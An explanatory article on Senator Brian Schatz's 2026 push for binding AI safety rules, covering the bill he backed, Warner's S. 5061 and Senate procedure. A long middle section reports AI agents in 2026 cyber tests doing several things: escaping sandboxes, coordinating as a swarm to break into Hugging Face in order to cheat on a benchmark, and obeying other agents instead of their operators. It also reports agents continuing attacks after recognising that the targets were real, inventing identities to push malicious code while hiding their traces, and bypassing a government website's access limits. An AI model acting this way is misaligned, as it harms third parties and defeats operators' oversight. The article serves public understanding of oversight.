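# Senator Brian Schatz's call for AI oversight that keeps humans in control

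## Who is Brian Schatz, and what did he ask Congress to do?

Brian Schatz, a Democrat, is the senior United States senator from Hawaiʻi and has held his seat since 2012. In the autumn of 2026 he was among the members of Congress pressing for binding safety rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Honolulu Civil Beat, a nonprofit newsroom in Hawaiʻi, published an interview on 5 October 2026 in which he explained why. Its reporter Nick Grube spoke with him in Washington just after he and two fellow Democrats, Mark Warner of Virginia and Andy Kim of New Jersey, had tried to force a vote on their AI Risk Management and Security Act. A single Republican objection on 29 September stopped the bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and make companies show new models to the government before release.

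Schatz sees regulation as the way to lower the odds of an AI catastrophe, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). He does not claim to know whether AI agents are going to kill people, but he wants to make it less likely. He told Grube that AI may change the world more than any earlier invention. He also said that agents are already getting loose and doing real harm, and that the companies building them should not be the ones regulating them.

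The article's headline quotes the phrase "humans in control", and in the line beneath it, Schatz urges Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens. On the day of the failed vote, he used the term "catastrophic event" with reporters, as Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Warner had been more specific two weeks earlier, in a Reuters interview that The Straits Times carried as *'I'm not a doomer'*. He imagined swarms of AI agents taking over a banking system, a water system or a hospital, but called talk of human extinction "over the top". Both men back the bill, although Schatz leaves open the possibility of extinction and Warner dismisses it.

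Schatz wanted the law soon. He told reporters that if an AI catastrophe came before the November election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Otherwise, it should take up the subject in the "lame-duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

He also wanted the rules to be mandatory, and on the Senate floor he pointed to the companies' financial incentives. Several AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in what he called "the biggest IPOs in human history". He asked whether they would voluntarily hold back when they could be raising the value of their offerings. He said he was not questioning any individual chief executive or board. His argument would apply even to a company run by conscientious people, since they too would answer to shareholders. He was clearly responding to the White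 House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed with President Trump the same day. Roll Call reported that when Trump was asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered that they are "outstanding people".

### Models, agents and control

Three terms run through everything Schatz and his colleagues said that week.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic and OpenAI are the American companies best known for making them, according to Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The term is too loose for a law, so each bill sets its own definition, which determines which companies it covers. One House bill, the Frontier Act, would scale a developer's duties to its revenue and resources, according to WLRN in *With doomsday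 AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using software and the internet, with little or no human direction. An ordinary chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, whereas an agent can run the code, send the message or log in to the account itself. If it misunderstands its instructions, or follows them in a way nobody wanted, it may do damage before anyone reads its output.

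*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. The term is meant for cases like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which one of its agents went rogue during a security test and hacked into another company. Many harmful uses of AI fall outside the term. If an insurer sets up its software to turn down claims and it wrongly turns down a patient's claim, the patient is harmed, but the software is doing what the insurer wants.

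Lawmakers have addressed the two halves separately. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July, addresses the second. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending them or shutting them down. Schatz's bill relates more to the first, since it would require developers to let government testers examine a model for dangerous behaviour a set number of days before its release. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go much further, WLRN reported, with a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence". Schatz's bill would allow companies to keep building more capable models but put conditions on their release.

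### Career and posts

Schatz taught at Punahou School in Honolulu and worked for nonprofits before winning a seat in the Hawaiʻi House of Representatives in 1998, according to *Contender to Replace Durbin as Senate Democrat Whip Is Pro-Abortion, Pro-LGBTQ* in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. He ran for the US House in 2006 and lost, chaired the state Democratic Party, and became lieutenant governor in 2010. When Senator Daniel Inouye died in office in 2012, the governor appointed Schatz to the seat. He won a special election in 2014 and full terms in 2016 and 2022, the last with more than 71 percent of the vote.

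He has spent most of that time in his party's leadership. In January 2017 he joined the team of chief deputy whips. A whip's main job is to help find votes, according to Civil Beat's *Schatz Named Chief Deputy Whip* (2017). After the 2022 election he also became deputy conference secretary, a post his party had just created. His office said in *Schatz Elevated In Senate Democratic Leadership To Deputy Conference Secretary* that he would remain chief deputy whip, and he still held that post when he spoke to Grube.

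Senate Democrats later elected Schatz whip, the second-ranking post in their caucus, on 1 December 2026, to replace the retiring Dick Durbin of Illinois. He ran unopposed, according to Smith and Worcester (2026), in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*. Democrats won the Senate in the midterms and will hold 56 of its 100 seats when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Alex Padilla of California takes over as chief deputy whip, as the Senate Democratic Caucus announced in *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026).

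Before a vote, a whip counts likely supporters, finds out what the doubters want, and tells the leader whether the bill is worth bringing up. This gives the whip real influence, but the majority leader decides what reaches the Senate floor, so a whip who cares about a bill still has to persuade the leader to spend time on it.

Schatz is also a senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department. The department already employs AI safety researchers and would house the proposed board. Committee members can question officials, offer amendments and vote on bills before they reach the full Senate, but the chair sets the agenda. In 2026 the chair was Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who objected to the bill. The committee's top Democrat was Maria Cantwell of Washington, according to Reuters.

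### How a bill gets through the Senate

When a senator introduces a bill, it usually goes to the committee that covers its subject. The chair decides whether to hold hearings and a vote. If the committee approves the bill, the majority leader may call it up on the floor. Senators can debate it there almost without limit, so opponents can stall it until 60 of the 100 senators vote to move on. Final passage then requires a simple majority. The House must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto.

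As a shortcut, a senator can ask for *unanimous consent* to pass a bill immediately. The bill then passes without a recorded vote unless at least one senator objects. The Senate handles much of its uncontroversial business this way, but senators also try it with bills they expect to fail, because it forces an opponent to object in public. Warner asked for unanimous consent on 29 September, for a bill so new that it did not yet have a number.

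That same month, senators tried both unanimous consent and a procedural vote to advance another AI bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerned the effect of data centres on household electricity bills. The House had passed it by 417 votes to 3. Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who championed it in the Senate, first asked for unanimous consent. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, proposed passing his own, stronger bill instead, but a Republican objected and neither bill passed, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Republican leaders then held a procedural vote on Husted's bill on 30 September. The vote was 57 to 43 in favour, short of the 60 votes needed, the Associated Press reported in *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026).

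Schatz was one of the 43. All but four Democrats opposed the measure, arguing that it only asked state regulators to consider a standard and bound nobody. A day after one Republican had stopped his bill, he helped stop a Republican bill that a majority of senators supported. He objected to both the data centre bill and the White House accord because he thought optional rules were not worth much.

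### His record on AI

Schatz was working on AI years before most voters had used it. His AI in Government Act, which became law in 2020, dealt with how federal agencies adopt AI. By July 2024 he was sponsoring a bill on labelling AI-made content and leading an effort to get answers from OpenAI about its safety practices, transparency and whistleblower protections. A release from his office, *Schatz Meets With White House Science And Tech Director*, lists this work alongside two meetings he had that day, one with the White House science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, and one at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the most severe risks from AI. He had therefore heard the argument about catastrophic risk at least two years before he made it on the Senate floor.

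In those years he mostly asked companies for information. In a letter with the Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma and the Democrat Chris Coons of Delaware, he pressed for public disclosure of developments affecting security and user safety. The senators argued, in the text published by Britt's office, that outside evaluators can assess a model's risks only if they have such information, and that governments and consumers can then make better decisions. The labelling bills would also require disclosure to the public. Schatz introduced the latest of them in June 2026 with Warner and John Curtis, a Utah Republican. It would require clear labels on AI-made content and notice to people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026).

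Schatz next turned to jobs. His office told Axios in February 2026 that he was planning a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on the revenues of AI companies (*Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, 2026). The tax rate would rise with revenue, and companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable income. The money would pay for retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs.

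He also fought the Trump administration over who gets to regulate AI. The dispute concerned *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order meant to hold back state AI laws. An executive order is weaker than a statute, and this one relied partly on threatening to withhold federal funds from states that regulated AI. Schatz called the idea of stopping the states "absurd and dangerous" in a statement his office published as *Schatz Statement On Trump Order Banning States From Regulating AI*.

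In March 2026 he and five other Democrats followed up with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order. The White House argued that conflicting state laws would slow American companies down in a global race (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, 2026). Schatz replied that Congress was responsible for getting the technology right, but that states should not be punished for acting in the meantime. He was defending state laws as a stopgap, so he still needs Congress to act, and he is not committed to keeping all of those laws once it does.

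In May 2026, Schatz gave Civil Beat a long interview, which his office reprinted as *Sen. Brian Schatz Has 'A Fair Amount Of Hope' In Congress*. He mentioned worries about AI's effects on intellectual property, schools, energy use and creative work, but did not talk about catastrophe. He hoped AI would help with medical research and treatment, and that language models could spare people the misery of hunting for the right government form. He thought nobody should need more than ten minutes on the phone to get what they need from their government. Asked for his priorities for the year, he did not include AI safety among them, naming instead funding for Native Hawaiians, a bill he had written with Cruz to keep children under 13 off social media, and reform of energy permitting.

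By late September it was the subject of a floor speech. Schatz's focus had shifted from deception, lost jobs and unfair treatment to systems that their makers cannot control. His September bill would require companies to meet enforceable standards, whereas the disclosure bills only require them to tell the public something. He had not dropped his earlier causes, and his labelling bill with Curtis dates from that June.

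Schatz also supported legal limits on AI in May. He said in that interview that some insurers were using AI to reject claims that no medical professional had looked at, a practice he called "really evil" and wanted the law to forbid. Such a ban would apply to companies that use AI, whereas the bill he took to the floor in September would apply to the companies that build it, starting before the public has used it.

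## What had AI systems done to cause the alarm?

Schatz turned to AI safety after a series of disclosures between mid-July and late September 2026. Three AI companies, a British government institute and the Australian government reported that AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems or tried to. All of the agents were being tested at the time. Nobody had told them to attack the targets they chose, and in most cases weeks passed before anyone understood what they had done.

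### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had moved through part of its production systems, the computers that run its live service, over the previous weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous AI agent system but could not say whose it was. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the break-in, and its staff used AI to analyze a log of over 17,000 events. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a company's services. Staff found no tampering with public models and datasets, and they reported the break-in to law enforcement.

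The investigators first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to a freely available model that it could run on its own machines.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intrusion had come from its own AI agents. It published a fuller account five weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had been measuring how well several of its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left off many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do. The agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's research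 systems to reach the internet, then searched for answers on other companies' computers.

An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, took part in some of it. OpenAI did not say in its August post how many agents were involved. The agents, a few of which called themselves a "swarm", divided the work through a message board they had improvised on an internal service. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for credentials and others coordinated.

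OpenAI could have caught the agents' activity much sooner. The first note on the message board dates from 12 May, during training, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating. In early July the agents generated so much traffic that the internal service crashed. Security staff closed one route and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had both the message board and their internet access back. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI traced the break-in to them after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

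The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and some of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. One agent had already broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, an AI cloud company. At OpenAI, agents took administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products.

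The agents did all this to cheat on a test. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checks how an agent got its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to try to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

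In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, objected to the word "rogue", arguing that the agent had a task and cheated at it. He made this argument the day after OpenAI came forward, and the August account complicates it. By then OpenAI had found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Others read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. Woodward is right that nothing here looks like rebellion, but agents that take orders from one another instead of their operators are a bigger problem than a single agent that cheats.

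OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and, as of late August, was still delaying its largest planned training run of this kind. Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day, and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

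OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to release a model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. Astra did so well in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol lower, at "High", and the research model behind most of the break-in was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents running on Astra got out in the same way, they could be considerably more dangerous.

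### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and published its findings a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found that in six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April.

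In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

The models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

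- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. Over four runs it extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then talked itself into thinking that it was still in the simulation.
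- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. That description fits the research model's behaviour and much of what Mythos 5 did. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because a false belief could no longer explain why that model continued. Anthropic also noted that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish a trend.

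Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A wider search of 481 million transcripts later brought the number of cases to four, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. In September Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reported that OpenAI had also found a setup error at Irregular that connected some of OpenAI's agents to the internet.

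### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, using access that developers grant voluntarily. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The team shut down the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) described the events a week later.

The institute had been comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. To see the most the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents did not have to escape from anything to get online, but in 10 runs they went beyond the simulated network and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

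Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, and in one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures need some care because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent was trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. It also left public notes for other agents working on the same challenge, some of which found and used them.

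The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in a sealed-off environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that several cases had narrowly avoided harm and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

A faulty prompt explains part of this. In some runs, it led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could finish the task only by exceeding its permitted limits, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and called the evidence mixed. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, was more certain, telling Daily Sabah that Mythos 5 had deceived people with "apparent awareness" that its target was real, and that Anthropic therefore understood its models less well than it thought. AISI's findings support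 his claim of deception, since nobody had instructed the agent to invent identities, but they do not yet support his claim of awareness.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

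### An Australian government website

In these tests, the companies and the institute had told their agents to hack, and the agents hacked the wrong targets. The nature of the tests is a weaker explanation for a case that Australia made public in late September, days before Schatz spoke on the Senate floor.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. A statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, denied it some of the information it was looking for. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, but according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), it got around the restriction, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

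OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the agency concerned on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also wanted to know why his government's systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

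### Evidence since the interview

Four days after Civil Beat published its interview with Schatz, Anthropic disclosed more cases, some of them from its staff's everyday use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The cases matter mainly because they resemble the Australian one, in that an agent with a task met a barrier and went around it.

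### The warnings of September

As these disclosures came out, people inside the AI companies were issuing much darker warnings. Jacob Coxon's resignation helped draw attention to them. A researcher resigning from Anthropic warned that AI's own developers sincerely believe it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that the remark jolted some members of Congress while they were still away from Washington.

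Grube wrote that industry insiders were warning of human extinction, linking to a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted Hubinger on the Senate floor as saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also published an essay in September. He fears that humans could lose control of the technology. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) lists Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the executives who have voiced similar concerns. Some of them had been doing so for years. Musk spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023, and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four in 2025,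 according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By September 2026, lawmakers had a list of actual break-ins to consider alongside these warnings.

These incidents do not settle the argument between the insiders and Mark Warner, who finds talk of extinction "over the top". In the Hugging Face incident, many agents pooled their discoveries and worked their way through a company's servers, much like a small version of the swarms that Warner does worry about. To cause extinction, agents would also have to keep going after people tried to shut them down and have some means of killing on an enormous scale, and none of the incidents involved either.

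The insiders are mostly talking about models that do not exist yet, so the lack of such evidence today does not refute them. Their strongest support is the pace of improvement and OpenAI's admission that its models are reaching a level of capability that could allow "real loss of control". But an estimate like Amodei's one in four is a judgement that could not be calculated from past incidents. The case for the bill does not depend on who is right about extinction, since Warner backs it because he fears lesser disasters.

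### Are agents already causing real harm?

Schatz told Grube that agents were already escaping and causing real harm. He was right about the harm, which was like that of a burglary. Agents took credentials, private code and live business data from organisations that had no part in the tests. A person who did the same on purpose could expect a police investigation. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

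The harm was small by the standards of ordinary cybercrime, though. Hackers who struck the Australian insurer Medibank in 2022 compromised the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million people, according to Cyprus Mail. No AI agent is known to have done anything close to that. Nobody reported an injury, a death or the failure of an essential service in any of the AI incidents.

"Escaping" is less accurate as a general description. OpenAI's agents did break out of a closed environment, but Anthropic's went through a connection that people had left open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. The agents were also running on computers that their operators could turn off, so they were not beyond anyone's reach, as the word suggests. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself elsewhere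 or deliberately tried to escape.

So the incidents do not amount to a lasting loss of control. But operators who cannot stop an agent promptly have lost control for a time, and operators have been slow to detect these incidents. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* identifies who knew, and when, as the question most likely to matter after an incident. Based on public reporting at the time, it estimated that OpenAI took about a week to recognize its escaped agents. OpenAI's later timeline makes it 54 days, from the first unintended internet access on 26 May to the alert on 19 July. The Australian breach also went undiscovered for 54 days. Anthropic's earliest case sat unnoticed in its records from April until late July, and might have stayed there longer if OpenAI had not come forward.

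The off switch worked each time, but for weeks nobody knew there was a reason to use it. When OpenAI's security team stepped in, in early July, the agents were back online within days. Schatz's argument would have been stronger if he had talked less about escape and more about the delay in noticing the problem. The agents were only seeking answers to test questions, and an agent with a more destructive aim could have done far more in the same 54 days.

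## What would the bill he backed require?

The AI Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with authority over the companies that build frontier models. Those companies would have to meet the board's technical standards and security controls, put safety plans in place, and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

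Warner had planned to ask the Senate on 24 September to pass a bill on pre-release testing, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). He made the request five days later, telling colleagues the bill was "as pared down as possible", Roll Call reported. The bill put off questions about jobs and legal liability for what AI agents do. Warner argued that Congress might never reach those questions if it got safety wrong.

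Roll Call's summary covers the bill's main duties but not its definitions, its penalties or the make-up of the board. Warner's earlier bill, S. 5061, covers all of these in detail and shows how he approached the same problems in July, but the two bills differ too much to assume that the September one has the same provisions.

### What the board would decide

The board would write the standards itself and would decide most of their content after the bill passed.

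The summer's incidents suggest what such rules might require. A technical standard could require companies to run their monitors whenever they test a model's hacking ability, which OpenAI had failed to do. A security control could require someone to check before each test that the environment is cut off from the internet, which might have caught Anthropic's mistake. A board can add rules like these as new failures are discovered, without waiting for Congress to pass another law. But much then depends on the board's members, and Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the department too much authority.

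Safety plans are a weaker tool than mandatory standards. A company writes its own plan, and Roll Call does not report what a plan would have to contain or whether the board would have to approve it. If the board could only check that a plan existed, a careless company could comply with a poor one. On the Senate floor, Schatz based his case for the bill on mandatory standards, which would provide most of its protection.

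About two weeks before Warner made his request, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards, which the bill would provide. They also asked for mandatory independent audits. Roll Call mentions no such audits in the bill, but the board's access to new models would serve some of the same purpose because its testers would not work for the company.

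### A model due out on 1 March 2027

If the bill were in force, a company planning to release a model on 1 March 2027 would have to open it to the board by 15 January. Under S. 5061, the deadline would be 8 February. The rules in the summer of 2026 were looser than either. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June, invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). In this example, the company could submit its model from 30 January or decline to submit it at all.

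The 45 days of testing would not have to delay the release by 45 days, because the company could keep preparing for it while the board's testers worked. But developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. If the company retrained part of the model in February, the testers would have spent weeks on a slightly different version from the one about to be released. The bill would need a rule for how large a change restarts the 45 days.

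Suppose that on 10 January, during the company's own tests, the model breaks into another firm's server. The company would have to report the break-in by 9 February, or by 13 January if it posed an imminent threat to national security. With the shorter deadline, the board would hear about it two days before the board's access to the model had to begin. With the longer one, the board's testers could examine the model for 25 days without knowing about the break-in, and would then have only 20 days left.

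The board might not learn of a later incident until after the release. If the break-in happened on 5 February, an ordinary report would be due on 7 March, almost a week after the model came out. A company could report sooner, and the board might be able to write a standard requiring it to. But the two deadlines, as Roll Call describes them, would let a company release a model before reporting an incident. Requiring companies to report every known incident before a release would solve the problem.

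The company would also have to be the first to judge whether an incident was urgent, because it might be the only one that knew about the incident in the first 72 hours. It would have reasons to prefer the longer deadline.

### When would the clock start?

These dates are for a company that notices the incident on the day it happens. Companies seldom did in the summer's cases, so it matters whether the deadlines run from the incident or from its discovery. Roll Call does not say which the bill uses.

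A 72-hour deadline counted from 11 July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would have passed on 14 July, five days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in. No company can meet a deadline that passes before it discovers the incident. If counted from the alert, the deadline would have been 22 July, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July.

The date of discovery is hard to determine. One team at OpenAI had seen signs in late May that agents had reached the internet. If that team's knowledge had counted as the company's, a report would have been due within 30 days, by the end of June, before the agents got into Hugging Face.

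That also assumes that reaching the internet without permission counts as an incident. It probably would under S. 5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment, even if nobody has been harmed yet. If the September bill has a narrower definition, companies would report only after the damage, when the board could no longer help to prevent it.

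In the Australian case, OpenAI told the agency concerned exactly 30 days after discovering the breach. The delay that the prime minister complained about would therefore have been within the bill's ordinary deadline if the clock had started on discovery. Roll Call mentions no duty to tell the victims, so a company might be able to report to the board on time without telling the website's owner.

### Warner's July bill

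Warner introduced S. 5061 on 21 July, the same day that OpenAI admitted its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so he had drafted it before any AI company admitted to one of the summer's incidents. The bill was part of a package that also dealt with data centres, jobs and competition. It had no co-sponsors, according to *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science bills. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* reports that it was referred to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

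The bill covers a model if it performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. King & Spalding pointed out that this definition depends on what a model can do and sets no threshold for the computing power used to build it. Computing power is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as companies learn to build stronger models with less of it. A capability test is more closely tied to the danger, but somebody has to design and run it. The words "could be modified" also broaden the definition considerably, because they cover a model that looks harmless until an expert retrains it.

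An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would decide which capabilities count. It would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Until the board decided, developers would have to judge their own models, and King & Spalding advised them to be ready to document how they did so.

The make-up of this board is a possible model for the AI Safety Board. The director of NIST, the secretaries of commerce and the treasury, and the heads of two security agencies would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some independent of AI companies and some with ties to them. Members would need security clearances and would serve for up to three years, with one possible renewal. They would have to publicly disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that would directly benefit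 them or their employers. The board could only design evaluations and recommend good practice, not order companies to do anything.

Companies would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) each model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, along with the software needed to run it. The NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, could then test the models on its own machines.

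The NSA would also run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could check what a model might do to their systems before its release. A utility knows the weak points of its own equipment better than an AI company does. The test-bed is a direct response to the kind of disaster Warner talks about, such as agents taking over a water system.

After the tests, the NSA would share guidance that the company was free to ignore. The guidance would cover threats to the model's own security and foreign actors who might use the model for hacking, weapons or surveillance. It would not cover damage done by an agent with no foreign actor behind it. In July, Warner was mainly concerned with how America's enemies might use a frontier model. The incidents that raised concerns about models acting by themselves came to light over the following weeks.

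Companies would have to give the NSA access to their models, but would not have to follow its advice. A company that failed to provide access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the guidance, or at least $36.5 million over a full year. Before going to court, the attorney general would have to give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. A company could therefore skip the 21 days, release its model and apparently avoid any fine by doing both within a week of getting caught. Withdrawal would not work for a model whose weights the company had published, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

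Companies would also have to enter each frontier model in a NIST registry before putting it on the market, though they could contest whether they need to. King & Spalding calls the registry public, but the bill uses "available to the public" only to describe the models in it, so it is unclear whether the public could read the list.

Incident reporting would be voluntary. NIST would have a year to set up a channel through which companies, researchers and others could report incidents, and a public database that left out the names of those affected unless they agreed. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. Sen. Mark Warner's office says in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) that this was modeled on the reporting system in aviation. Such systems are based on the idea that people report near misses more readily when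 they do not expect to be punished.

### What changed by September

| | S. 5061 (July) | AI Risk Management and Security Act (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines new models | National Security Agency | AI Safety Board |
| Access before release | 21 days | 45 days |
| Government rules on safety | Voluntary guidance and recommendations | Enforceable standards and security controls |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
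| Sponsors | Warner | Warner, Schatz and Kim |

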